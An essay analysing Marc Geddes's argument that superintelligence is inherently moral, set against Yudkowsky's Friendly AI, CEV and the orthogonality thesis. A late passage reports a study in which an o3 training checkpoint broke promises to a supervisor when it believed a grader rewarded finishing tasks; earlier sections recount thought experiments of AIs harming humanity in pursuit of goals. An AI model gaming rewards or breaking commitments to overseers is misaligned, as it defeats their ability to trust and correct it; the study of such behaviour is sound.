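# Marc Geddes's theories of universal morality and Friendly AI

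## Who was Marc Geddes, and what was he disputing with Yudkowsky?

Marc Geddes, a New Zealander, wrote about artificial intelligence and ethics on internet mailing lists in the 2000s. He believed in one objective morality, true regardless of what anyone wants or believes, and thought every mind already contains it. On this view, a machine that became intelligent enough would see that morality clearly and would be good. Geddes was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who held that a machine would be benevolent only if its designers worked out how to make it so. Yudkowsky called such a machine "Friendly AI."

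The disagreement affects how such machines should be built. If intelligence brings goodness with it, a designer who gets a machine's values somewhat wrong can expect the machine to correct them as it grows smarter. Otherwise, the machine becomes very capable but still has the wrong values.

### The SL4 mailing list

Geddes first made his case on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), an email discussion list that Yudkowsky founded. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky had written about people's inability to think coherently about future technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. He split SL4 off from the Extropians list, an older forum for futurists, so that people could discuss the most shocking level. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The Singularity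 Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that published Yudkowsky's work and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded that July.

The SL4 mailing list had a moderator and a fairly high bar for entry. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a message about the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over another round of the basics. According to its web page, the SL4 chat room was "sometimes newbie-friendly," unlike the mailing list. In practice, newcomers had to be willing to argue from premises that outsiders would have questioned: that machines could surpass human intelligence and go on to improve themselves, and that this event, the Singularity, would decide humanity's future.

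Whether the result would be safe was still an open question. The early member remembers it as an important topic on the list, and recalls Yudkowsky arguing at length that advanced AI is dangerous by default. Geddes was not persuaded. The member eventually was, but adds that some people never were.

### Friendly AI, and why intelligence would not be enough

Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system past that threshold, however advanced. A designer therefore cannot rely on the machine staying limited or believing something false, because such measures may work for a time but "will fail utterly in the long term." Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could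 control the machine by force, so the designer has to get the machine's own goals right.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe outward behavior that a person would roughly call friendly. He did not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. He conceded that twenty futurists would give twenty accounts of what friendly behavior is, but he attributed some of the disagreement to differing beliefs about facts. He imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer deaths, and each believes that its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which belief is true and direct the cars accordingly.

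A more intelligent machine has an advantage in a case like this because it is better at finding out what prevents accidents. But the example works only because both factions and the controller already care about saving lives. Better knowledge settles how to save lives but doesn't explain where that concern came from.

The same book describes a skeptic who imagines asking an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The AI turns the Solar System into computing hardware for the task and wipes out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky observed that the story is forceful because everyone who hears it, including the skeptic, immediately recognizes the AI's behavior as unfriendly. People have "internal cognitive complexity that we use to make judgement calls about Friendliness." He hoped designers could build a machine that fully understood that complexity, in which case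 they might not need to compromise on the design.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had addressed a version of the question of whether a machine would pick all this up by itself as it got smarter. Michael Lorrey had suggested that a superintelligence built by humans would be a product of millions of years of evolution, and would soon grasp that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that being built by evolved beings is different from being a product of evolution, and that nobody may automatically conclude that the machine would share its builders' behaviors. His argument concerns the burden of proof. Human ancestry gives no grounds for expecting gratitude or kindness in something with a different origin, though this does not show that a machine would lack them.

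Yudkowsky gave a later example, which Bill Hibbard, another critic of the Singularity Institute's approach, quotes in a message to the list, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). It concerns an AI whose goal is human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language, which human experts train it to recognize. Yudkowsky pointed out that a euphoria drug would satisfy that goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins." The goal would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Extra intelligence makes the outcome worse here because it gives the AI ways to produce smiles without pleasing people, whereas Geddes expected extra intelligence to make the outcome better.

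The general claim behind Yudkowsky's position is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Geddes was arguing against this idea before the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis in 2012, four years after the last of the Geddes texts discussed here. Bostrom also contributed to SL4 in these years. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, thanks him there for sharing an essay on how evolution could lead to dystopian outcomes.

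In 2004 Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. "Volition" here means what a person wants, including what they would want on reflection. The proposal, now usually called CEV, was first named Collective Volition. Announcing it that June in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was happy for him to go ahead. Another SL4 member took the collective volition to be data that the AI would consult. Yudkowsky (2004) corrected this on 12 June in *Re: Collective Volition*, writing that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition."

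Both CEV and the hope that a smart machine will find its own way to goodness allow the machine to end up wiser than its programmers. Yudkowsky already wanted this in 2001, when he wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He was describing an ideal, before any engineering trade-offs, and he treated it as something a designer would have to achieve, whereas Geddes thought minds had this ability naturally.

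### Geddes's writings

Geddes appears here through his public writing alone. He posted from a New Zealand email address and signed a long metaphysical paper from Auckland in September 2006; by March 2008 he was signing from Sydney. His signature in 2004 advertised two websites, one for science fiction and fantasy and the other, riemannai.org, for "Science, A.I, Maths." No copy of riemannai.org has come to light. Five texts carry his argument:

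- 20 May 2004, SL4. Geddes (2004), in *More musings*, compares the idea of goodness to a hologram that every mind sees at some resolution, and restates what he calls the Fundamental Theorem of Morality.
- 5 August 2005, SL4. Geddes (2005), in *Geddes’s final hurrah*, gives four arguments for objective morality, then a fifth that combines them, and denies that volition is the foundation of mind or value.
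- 22 March 2008, Everything List. Geddes (2008), in *MCRT*, sorts all knowledge into 27 domains and concludes that Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, is not the whole of rationality.
- 30 August 2008, Everything List. Geddes (2008), in *10 Big Cog-Sci/AGI ideas*, lists ten claims about minds and the universe. The full title announces that he is ready to beat Yudkowsky.
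- 1 September 2008, Everything List. Geddes (2008), in *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, stages a conversation in the year 2100 between a superintelligence and a Yudkowsky revived from cryonic suspension.

The Everything List was separate from SL4. According to Timelines Wiki, Wei Dai had announced it in January 1998 as a forum for discussing modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real. Geddes had called his August 2005 post his exit from SL4, so in his 2008 texts he was addressing Yudkowsky from outside that forum. By then Yudkowsky was writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Geddes called his imaginary dialogue a response to the arguments there.

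Geddes's first post came before Yudkowsky announced Collective Volition in June 2004, so it can't have been a response to that announcement. Geddes says only that "Eli's recent posts" had sparked some ideas, without naming the posts. Fifteen months later, volition had become his main target.

Geddes's claim grew stronger over the four years. In his May 2004 post, he presented himself as a contributor to the same project, with "my own theory of Friendliness," and said designers still had to learn how to adjust a mind's particular goals so that the goodness already in it could "shine through." In August 2005, he maintained that intelligence above a certain threshold implies morality. In his September 2008 dialogue, the superintelligence agreed that any truly general intelligence is friendly by logical necessity and dismissed the unfriendly kind as "a chimera."

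He also claimed to have shown much more in some pieces than in others. In the 2005 post, he ended each argument by declaring objective morality proved. He introduced the ten ideas of August 2008 as "entertaining speculation only," with the justification still to come. The dialogue that followed two days later is fiction. Its Yudkowsky character asks whether Bayes is the secret to the universe and ends by admitting that he was wrong about all the big ideas. Geddes wrote both parts, so the dialogue is evidence only of what he thought Yudkowsky believed.

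Other work by Geddes survives in part or at second hand. He called the dialogue the last of three posts; the ten ideas are probably one of the other two, and the third is unidentified. In the 2004 post, he refers readers to an earlier message about the Fundamental Theorem and a sketch of it on the SL4 wiki, but neither has been found. The Auckland paper, Geddes (2006), in *Mathematico-Cognition*, is an earlier version of the March 2008 scheme. It already has 27 categories and treats the physical, the volitional and the mathematical as three equally fundamental aspects of reality.

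### Who answered him

A search of the SL4 archive found the two posts above and no reply to either, from Yudkowsky or anyone else. The search did not cover the archive's full index, or the comment threads on Overcoming Bias and its successor LessWrong, where Yudkowsky may have answered Geddes. This report therefore uses Yudkowsky's general writings on the same questions in place of direct replies.

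Yudkowsky was active on the list at the time. On 30 May 2004, ten days after Geddes's post, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: One or more AIs??*, answered Mark Waser about whether several Friendly AIs in close contact could catch one another's errors. Critics also received responses. A year earlier, Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had argued that the Singularity Institute ignored the political process, set no rigorous standards for words such as "valid" and "good", and defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out. He also objected that Bayesian reasoning is not a sufficient model of intelligence, as Geddes would in 2008 on different grounds. The institute responded, a lively discussion followed on SL4, and the institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI. Hibbard had worked through the institute's own documents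 point by point, whereas Geddes's two posts set out his own theory and quoted nothing of Yudkowsky's, which may have given people less to answer.

The only direct responses to a Geddes text that the search found come from Science Forums, a general discussion site. In *7625 please help me with this math problem*, a member called yrreg (2005) pasted a "Proposed technical definition of Friendliness" that Geddes had dated 19 January, and asked whether it made sense as mathematics. Geddes treats a concept as a function that lists everything to which the concept applies. He argues that no finite function can list every possible case of a concept like beauty or friendliness, so the exact function, U, is uncomputable. He defines U as the function that a superintelligence would understand at the "Omega Point," a hypothetical end of time at which the rate of computation becomes infinite. In his proposal,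 any actual friendly mind is a finite approximation, P, which is friendly because it takes in an approximation of any concept and returns a better one. Applied to itself, P yields an improved P′, and endless repetition converges on U.

The forum's mathematics moderator read the text twice and could make no sense of it. Another member, matt grime, objected that Geddes explains friendliness as "being ethical" without explaining what that means. He also objected that Geddes asserts that minds are utility functions, when the most one can reasonably say is that a utility function may model how a mind decides. Grime added that a function sorting beautiful things from the rest should be computable, because the universe contains finitely many objects. This last objection fails because Geddes was writing about all possible examples, not only existing ones, although he gives no argument that no finite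 function could sort the possible ones.

The complaint about undefined terms is harder to answer. Geddes specifies how P should behave as it improves, but he identifies its endpoint only as whatever a superintelligence would finally understand by friendliness. He does not show that any function with this self-correcting property exists. Without a separate account of U, nobody could tell whether a machine was approaching friendliness or something else.

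## Why did Geddes think a more intelligent mind would be a better one?

Geddes gave two reasons. In 2004 he argued that every mind already contains a complete idea of goodness, and that intelligence makes this idea clearer. In 2005 he argued that solving problems depends on value judgments, and that harder problems need more of them.

### The Fundamental Theorem of Morality

In his May 2004 post, Geddes compared concepts to holograms. If a hologram is cut in half, each half still shows the whole picture, only less sharply. He proposed that a slow mind and a brilliant one likewise have the same concept in view, but the brilliant one sees it at a higher resolution. People who can't define good and evil can still "kind of recognize" them, which he took to mean that they have the whole image in a blurred form. On this view, an AI that kept improving itself would see the image more and more sharply.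 It would be far ahead of humans morally but still share a frame of reference with them.

He connected the analogy to a formula that he called the Fundamental Theorem of Morality:

Universal Morality x Personal Morality = Mind

In Geddes's theory, Universal Morality is the complete idea of goodness, and there is only one. Personal Morality is the set of arbitrary goals a mind has because of its physical makeup. In humans, evolution supplied these goals. Geddes uses "mind" to mean the resulting goal system. All differences between minds come from Personal Morality, which also blurs the image of goodness. People become more moral by adjusting their Personal Morality, at first through self-discipline and eventually by altering their own biology.

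Geddes called the formula a theorem but gave no proof in the post. He also never defined the multiplication. He described the "x" only as the interaction between two images, without explaining how to measure either image or what happens when they interact. If Universal Morality is the same in every mind, the formula means that minds differ only in their Personal Morality. The formula would be equally good with "Universal Cruelty" in place of "Universal Morality".

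The hologram analogy has a related problem. Geddes wrote that people have a blurred image of both good and evil. If intelligence sharpens every concept, a smarter mind also sees evil more clearly, and Geddes has to explain why it would pursue good instead. His formula includes goodness as a part of every mind and leaves out evil, which assumes what he needed to prove.

The analogy implies that raising a mind's IQ sharpens its image of goodness, but the formula doesn't include intelligence. In the formula, Personal Morality causes the blur, and adjusting Personal Morality removes it. If Yudkowsky's AI that wants to produce smiles became smarter without changing that goal, the analogy implies that it would become better, but the formula gives no reason to expect any improvement.

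Geddes still left designers the job of adjusting Personal Morality. This concedes a lot to Yudkowsky, because somebody has to work out which of the machine's goals to change. Yudkowsky's designers still have the larger task, since they have to put the goodness in, while Geddes's only have to remove whatever obscures it. But even Geddes's designers would need some independent description of goodness. For example, parents favor their own children over strangers, and designers couldn't tell from Geddes's formula whether that is an evolved distortion or part of what goodness requires.

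### The argument from heuristics

In the third argument of his August 2005 post, Geddes defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems with limited computational resources, a definition he credited to Wei Dai. This argument does not assume that minds contain an image of goodness. Its definition of intelligence is respectable. Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, uses almost the same words and explains that the limit matters because many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. Armstrong adopts a similar definition in *General Purpose Intelligence*, although he is defending the orthogonality thesis.

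Geddes reasoned that an AI with limited time and memory cannot try every option, so it needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to examine first. He thought heuristics rest on value judgments, and pointed out that even mathematicians talk about an elegant proof or a beautiful argument. He concluded that any intelligence needs "a little of morality" mixed in with raw IQ in order to work.

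He then imagined a knob for turning up a mind's IQ. A smarter mind, he argued, can take on more complex problems. These have far more possible lines of argument, so the mind relies more on heuristics and therefore on value judgments. Past some threshold, which he did not specify, value judgments dominate problem-solving and intelligence becomes hard to distinguish from morality.

Chess is a good test of this argument. Suppose a player always has 35 moves to choose from, a round figure. Looking six turns ahead, counting both players' turns, gives 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.84 billion. A program that keeps only the best three moves at each turn examines 3⁶, or 729, about one in every 2.5 million. At twelve turns it examines roughly one line in 6.4 trillion. Geddes was therefore right that brute force soon fails, and that choosing well matters more as the problem grows.

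To pick its three moves, the program needs a rule that scores positions, perhaps by counting pieces and checking how exposed the king is. Suppose the program's owner wants it to lose, to encourage a child who is learning the game. It must recognize strong positions just as well, because it has to avoid them. On its own turns it keeps the three worst moves instead of the three best, so it still has 729 lines to examine and saves the same amount of computation. The same skill therefore serves opposite goals, and which moves count as "best" depends on the goal the owner sets.

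Geddes used "value judgment" both for judging that a move is promising and for judging that a goal is worth pursuing. Harder problems require more judgments about which moves are promising. Morality requires judgments about which goals are worth pursuing, and Geddes gave no reason in his argument to think that harder problems require those too.

The example of the mathematicians doesn't help Geddes much either. If they look for elegance because elegant approaches tend to work, elegance is a search aid, like the scoring rule in chess. Some mathematicians may value elegance for its own sake, as a terminal value. This is closer to what Geddes needed, and in 2008 he made beauty the universal value, but someone who loves elegant proofs can still be indifferent to other people.

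On its own, the heuristics argument shows only that an intelligent mind has to rank its options. Geddes may have seen this gap. In the argument that combines the others, he added that the value judgments behind good heuristics must be objective, and he based this on his separate claims about the laws of cognition and the free will of particles.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a similar position to Geddes's. It rejects as "highly unrealistic" the story of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips, on the grounds that the story assumes an absolute separation between values and intelligence, including heuristics. The chess program shows that needing heuristics is not enough to tie values to intelligence, but it is far narrower than a superintelligence, so it doesn't show whether the two can be separated at every level of intelligence.

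### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the general case for separating intelligence from final goals (terminal values), a view he called the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that a search for effective plans can serve any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine might have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal, and Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

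A defender of Geddes could answer that a superintelligence would form beliefs about right and wrong, and that those beliefs would motivate it to act. This answer fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he described ways his thesis could hold even if beliefs alone can motivate. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

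Bostrom considered the possibility that objective moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them. Even then, a machine could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. So Geddes could be wrong about intelligent machines even if he is right that morality is objective. He could define intelligence to include moral insight, but then he would need a reason to think that a machine built to plan and solve problems would have that insight. A machine that can only plan could still do enormous harm.

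According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. He excluded goals that are too complex to be workable and goals that refer to the machine's own intelligence. The denier must also believe that a human society that badly wanted to build such an algorithm would fail, even with a million years and huge resources, and that the society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts. Geddes would have to believe all of this about every seriously immoral goal.

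Human history makes that hard to accept. Armstrong observed that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that a few, such as Ted Kaczynski, did evil things. Geddes could say that all of them fell below his threshold. Since he never said where that threshold lies, human examples can't count for or against his view.

Others shared Geddes's view. Armstrong called the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally "surprisingly common." One version, from A. Kornai, draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI will also be safer.

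### Petersen's argument from unclear goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a better argument for Geddes's side than Geddes did. It starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. If a machine is to make as many paperclips as possible, someone has to decide whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has used up all the paper and people. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance. Petersen noted that Bostrom himself expected a machine to have to learn any complex goal.

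Learning a final goal is a strange idea, though. A machine can learn that mining ore is a good subgoal by checking whether it leads to more paperclips, but there is no further goal to check a final goal against. Petersen's solution was for the machine to seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs about the world, the possible versions of its goal and the available plans until they fit together.

Petersen then argued that this process would lead the machine to take other people's goals into account. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine would find no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. It would plan for them to carry on its goals, and would see that its designers had planned for it to carry on theirs. The designers presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, and their goals are tied to those of other humans. A machine that tried to reconcile all these goals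 would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning, and Petersen compared the result to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

The chess objection doesn't apply to this argument, because Petersen's machine is working out what to pursue as well as how to pursue it. The argument is weakest where it moves from noticing other people's goals to adopting them. A machine could understand exactly what its designers wanted and treat this as a fact about them, with no bearing on what it should do. Petersen acknowledged the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. He thought the machine would differ from Caligula because it would believe the line between itself and others was blurred, but a coherent Caligula could presumably believe this too.

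Petersen's argument also excluded machines with simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble." He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is high enough to affect how much effort the danger deserves, but far from the logical necessity that Geddes claimed in 2008.

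### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) makes an argument closer to Geddes's own. It depends on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. A machine capable of taking over the world would need to reason well about almost everything, including mathematics. If it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can observe in the physical world, it should be able to discover moral truths too. Humans evolved to reproduce, yet they have learned to question some of their instincts. Bentham's Bulldog adds that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little, because one can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

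This is much like Geddes's sharpening hologram, without the claim that the image is in every mind from the start. Bentham's Bulldog is also less certain, assigning a probability of about 85% to moral realism and close to 50% to the orthogonality thesis. A commenter on the post objected that moral reasoning may depend on its starting assumptions, as geometry does. Euclid's parallel postulate seemed self-evident until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. Similarly, a mind that did not start by assuming that happiness is good might reason flawlessly and never conclude that it is.

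Even if the machine discovered the moral truths, it would still have to act on them. A 2025 post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, makes this explicit in a six-step version of the realist case. The first three steps concern only beliefs: moral facts exist, intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, and those include true moral beliefs. The fourth is that believing something to be wrong is a strong motive not to do it. The author grants that a reader who sees no general connection between moral belief and motivation can stop at this step.

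In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Dung answers that this would at most give the machine moral understanding. A superintelligence could write the world's best ethics papers and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Adopting a morally better goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would have no reason to change. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a football player who wants their team to win. A player who lost that desire might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the player's present standards.

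People sometimes change their deepest goals. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. Dung replies that a machine's deepest goals may be more like basic human drives, such as the need for food and air, which people don't revise, and that machines may differ from humans in any case. A machine might still reform itself as Scrooge did, but these replies are a reason not to count on it.

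Some philosophers accept a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If moral truths exist, as moral realists believe, and a superintelligence could know them, internalism seems to guarantee that it would want to be good. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism.

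Dung responds that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not have prevented the killing. Dung's response seems right to me, because internalism sets a condition for calling something a "judgment," and the machine need not meet it.

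Being good also differs from being Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires the machine to benefit humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow objective values whatever its designers want. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing humanity were objectively good, the machine should do it. Geddes used "Friendliness" and "Goodness" interchangeably. He expected humans to recognize the machine's morality as a sharper version of their own, but he gave no argument that it would favor them.

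Dung also considers reinforcement learning, which engineers use today to train AI systems. The system receives a reward for certain results and gradually gets better at obtaining it. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one such as a score for going in circles in a video game. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

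Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied what such training did to OpenAI's o3. They compared early and late versions from a single training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that the automated grader scoring its work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. With more training, the model's honesty came to depend more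 on what it thought would earn a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better problem-solvers become better people. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and more training of this kind is not the same as more intelligence. The results therefore reveal very little about a superintelligence, and Geddes could argue that o3 falls below his threshold.

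## Why did Geddes reject human volition as the basis of Friendly AI?

In August 2005, Geddes argued that what people want cannot be the basis of value, because wanting depends on something deeper that is the same in every mind. He criticized "Volition" without naming Coherent Extrapolated Volition, but that proposal, which Yudkowsky had made the year before, is the obvious target. The superintelligence in Geddes's 2008 dialogue also dismisses it.

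### How Coherent Extrapolated Volition would work

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond he wants. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and decides to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Handing him box A would therefore not help him, even though he chose it.

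CEV applies this idea to everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. The AI would model people's minds to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred has decided to murder Steve out of hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. If the plan would horrify Fred once his hatred faded, the murder is not part of his volition. The AI would also model how people influence one another as they mature.

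The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among these extrapolated wishes and no strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

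While still writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that some of these rules might belong in a later system. He came to see CEV as an "initial dynamic," a starting procedure for asking what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different procedure or no AI at all.

In his June 2004 correction on SL4, Yudkowsky also explained that the AI should not treat human wishes as targets to satisfy, because it might then alter people to make their wishes easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to work out what extrapolated humanity would decide, not only what it would want. Those decisions include whether to seek the best possible outcome or settle for one that is good enough.

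A designer could instead program in a moral theory. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong four. Americans still living could remember when black people rode in the back of the bus, and later generations may be just as appalled by something that seems normal now. A short list may also be incomplete. If humans have hundreds of drives and the list covers ten, the machine will ignore the rest, and might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

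Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. He would not want them to program their own convictions into it, so he thought he should not program in his. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called this "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about Friendly AI.

CEV allows for the possibility that Geddes is right about morality. If some moral argument is so self-evident that every open-minded human would accept it, CEV would find it and act on it. Yudkowsky considered this unlikely, though at sixteen he had believed that a powerful self-improving machine would need no further guidance to be Friendly. Geddes's 2004 theory gives a reason to expect CEV to succeed. If every mind contains the same idea of goodness, people who thought better should see it more clearly. CEV also includes something like Geddes's adjustment of Personal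 Morality, because it takes account of people's wish to be better than they are.

### Laws of thought

In his first argument, Geddes claimed that thinking about volition requires laws of cognition, which determine how thoughts correspond to physical events in the brain. He considered these laws objective because they are the same for every thinking being, and more important than volition because nobody could reason about a desire or act on it without them. He concluded that value rests on "self actualization" rather than volition. He defined self actualization as the ability to understand and act on one's true nature, by which he meant these laws.

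If such laws of cognition exist, they apply equally to a torturer's brain and a nurse's, so they can't be what makes the nurse's conduct better. If acting on one's true nature means acting in accordance with these laws, everyone always does it. Similarly, the laws of digestion are the same for all humans, but nobody can learn from them whether eating meat is wrong.

Hibbard's *SIAI critique* records an earlier dispute about the Singularity Institute's guidelines, in which he replied that values can come only from other values. Geddes needed at least one premise about what is worth having, and his laws of cognition don't supply it.

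Geddes wrote in passing that when we help other people get what they want, we value the thinking that makes this possible as well as their desires. This is plausible, but it makes thinking valuable as a means of fulfilling desires, which puts volition first again. Something can be necessary for acting on a desire, as oxygen is, without being the foundation of value.

The argument also misreads Yudkowsky, who did not claim that volition is the foundation of mind. He held that brains produce all human statements about morality, that these statements have physical causes like everything else, and that having such causes does not diminish them. CEV extrapolates the whole process by which people make decisions, including their moral arguments, so it already includes much of the thinking that Geddes said volition leaves out.

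### Joining predictions to choices

In his second argument, Geddes pointed out that an intelligent being must not only make predictions but also assess the possible results of its actions and choose among them. Something therefore has to connect its predictions to its values, and Geddes argued that this connection is not itself a desire. It must also follow orderly rules, because random ones would be useless. He concluded that these rules are an objective morality.

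Decision theorists have a standard rule of this kind. For each action, take every possible outcome, multiply its probability by its value to the person choosing, and add up the results:

Expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

The person then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose one drug saves a patient 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the patient otherwise dies. A doctor who gives recovery a value of 1 and death a value of 0 gets 0.9 for the first drug and 0.2 for the second, and prescribes the first. A poisoner who reverses the values gets 0.1 and 0.8, and chooses the second. They agree about every probability and follow the same rule, but choose different drugs because the doctor wants the patient to live and the poisoner wants the patient to die.

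Geddes was right that a mind needs such a rule, and that the rule is different from the desires it serves. But the rule isn't a morality, because it leaves each person to supply the values. It also isn't the only orderly rule available. Someone could take the first option that is good enough, or refuse any option with more than a small chance of disaster. Yudkowsky had already raised this problem in his June 2004 message, noting that humans do not maximize expected value. He wanted extrapolated humanity to decide which rule to use. Geddes would have to show that there is one correct rule and that following it makes a mind good.

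### The Free Will Theorem

Geddes took his fourth argument from physics. The Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen had proved what they called the Free Will Theorem. Geddes quoted a one-sentence version: if experimenters have some free will, then elementary particles have some too. He reasoned that anything with free will has volition, and that morality follows from volition. He concluded that even particles are moral agents and that morality is a basic feature of the universe.

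The proof concerns an experiment on a type of particle. An experimenter picks three directions at right angles to one another and measures a quantity, the squared spin, along each. Quantum mechanics predicts two 1s and one 0, in some order. Kochen and Ernst Specker showed in 1967 that no set of predetermined results for every direction can obey this rule. A later version of their proof needs only 33 directions.

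The particle's results might still depend on which three directions the experimenter picks. To exclude this, Conway and Kochen (2006), in *The Free Will Theorem*, add a distant twin that always gives the same result as the first particle when both are measured along the same direction. One experimenter is on Earth and the other is on Mars, at least five light-minutes away, so information about one experimenter's choice cannot reach the other particle in time. The experimenter on Mars measures along only one direction. If that is one of the three directions used on Earth, the twin's result has to match, even though no information about the other two has reached it. The Earth particle's result for each direction therefore can't depend on the other two, so its results would have to come from the ready-made list that cannot exist.

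Conway and Kochen conclude that if the experimenters' choices are not a function of the information accessible to them, the particles' responses are not a function of the information accessible to the particles. *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008) defines a free choice more sharply, as one that is not a function of anything that happened earlier, and describes a particle's response as free "in exactly the same sense."

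Geddes wrote before either paper appeared and relied on an online account of a public lecture that Conway gave at the University of Auckland in January 2005. Immediately after the sentence Geddes quoted, a forum copy of that account, *Conway's Proof Of The Free Will Theorem*, explains that the particles' behavior is "not a function of their prior history." That definition does not involve wanting something, understanding it or having a reason for it.

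At the lecture, an audience member asked Conway whether he was confusing free will with randomness. According to a passage that a commenter quotes in *I will choose free will* (2009), Conway replied that free will seemed freer to him when it was "unhampered by judgment," and that anyone who disliked the theorem's name could call it the Free Whim Theorem. Geddes needed particles with judgment, because a moral agent must be able to tell better from worse.

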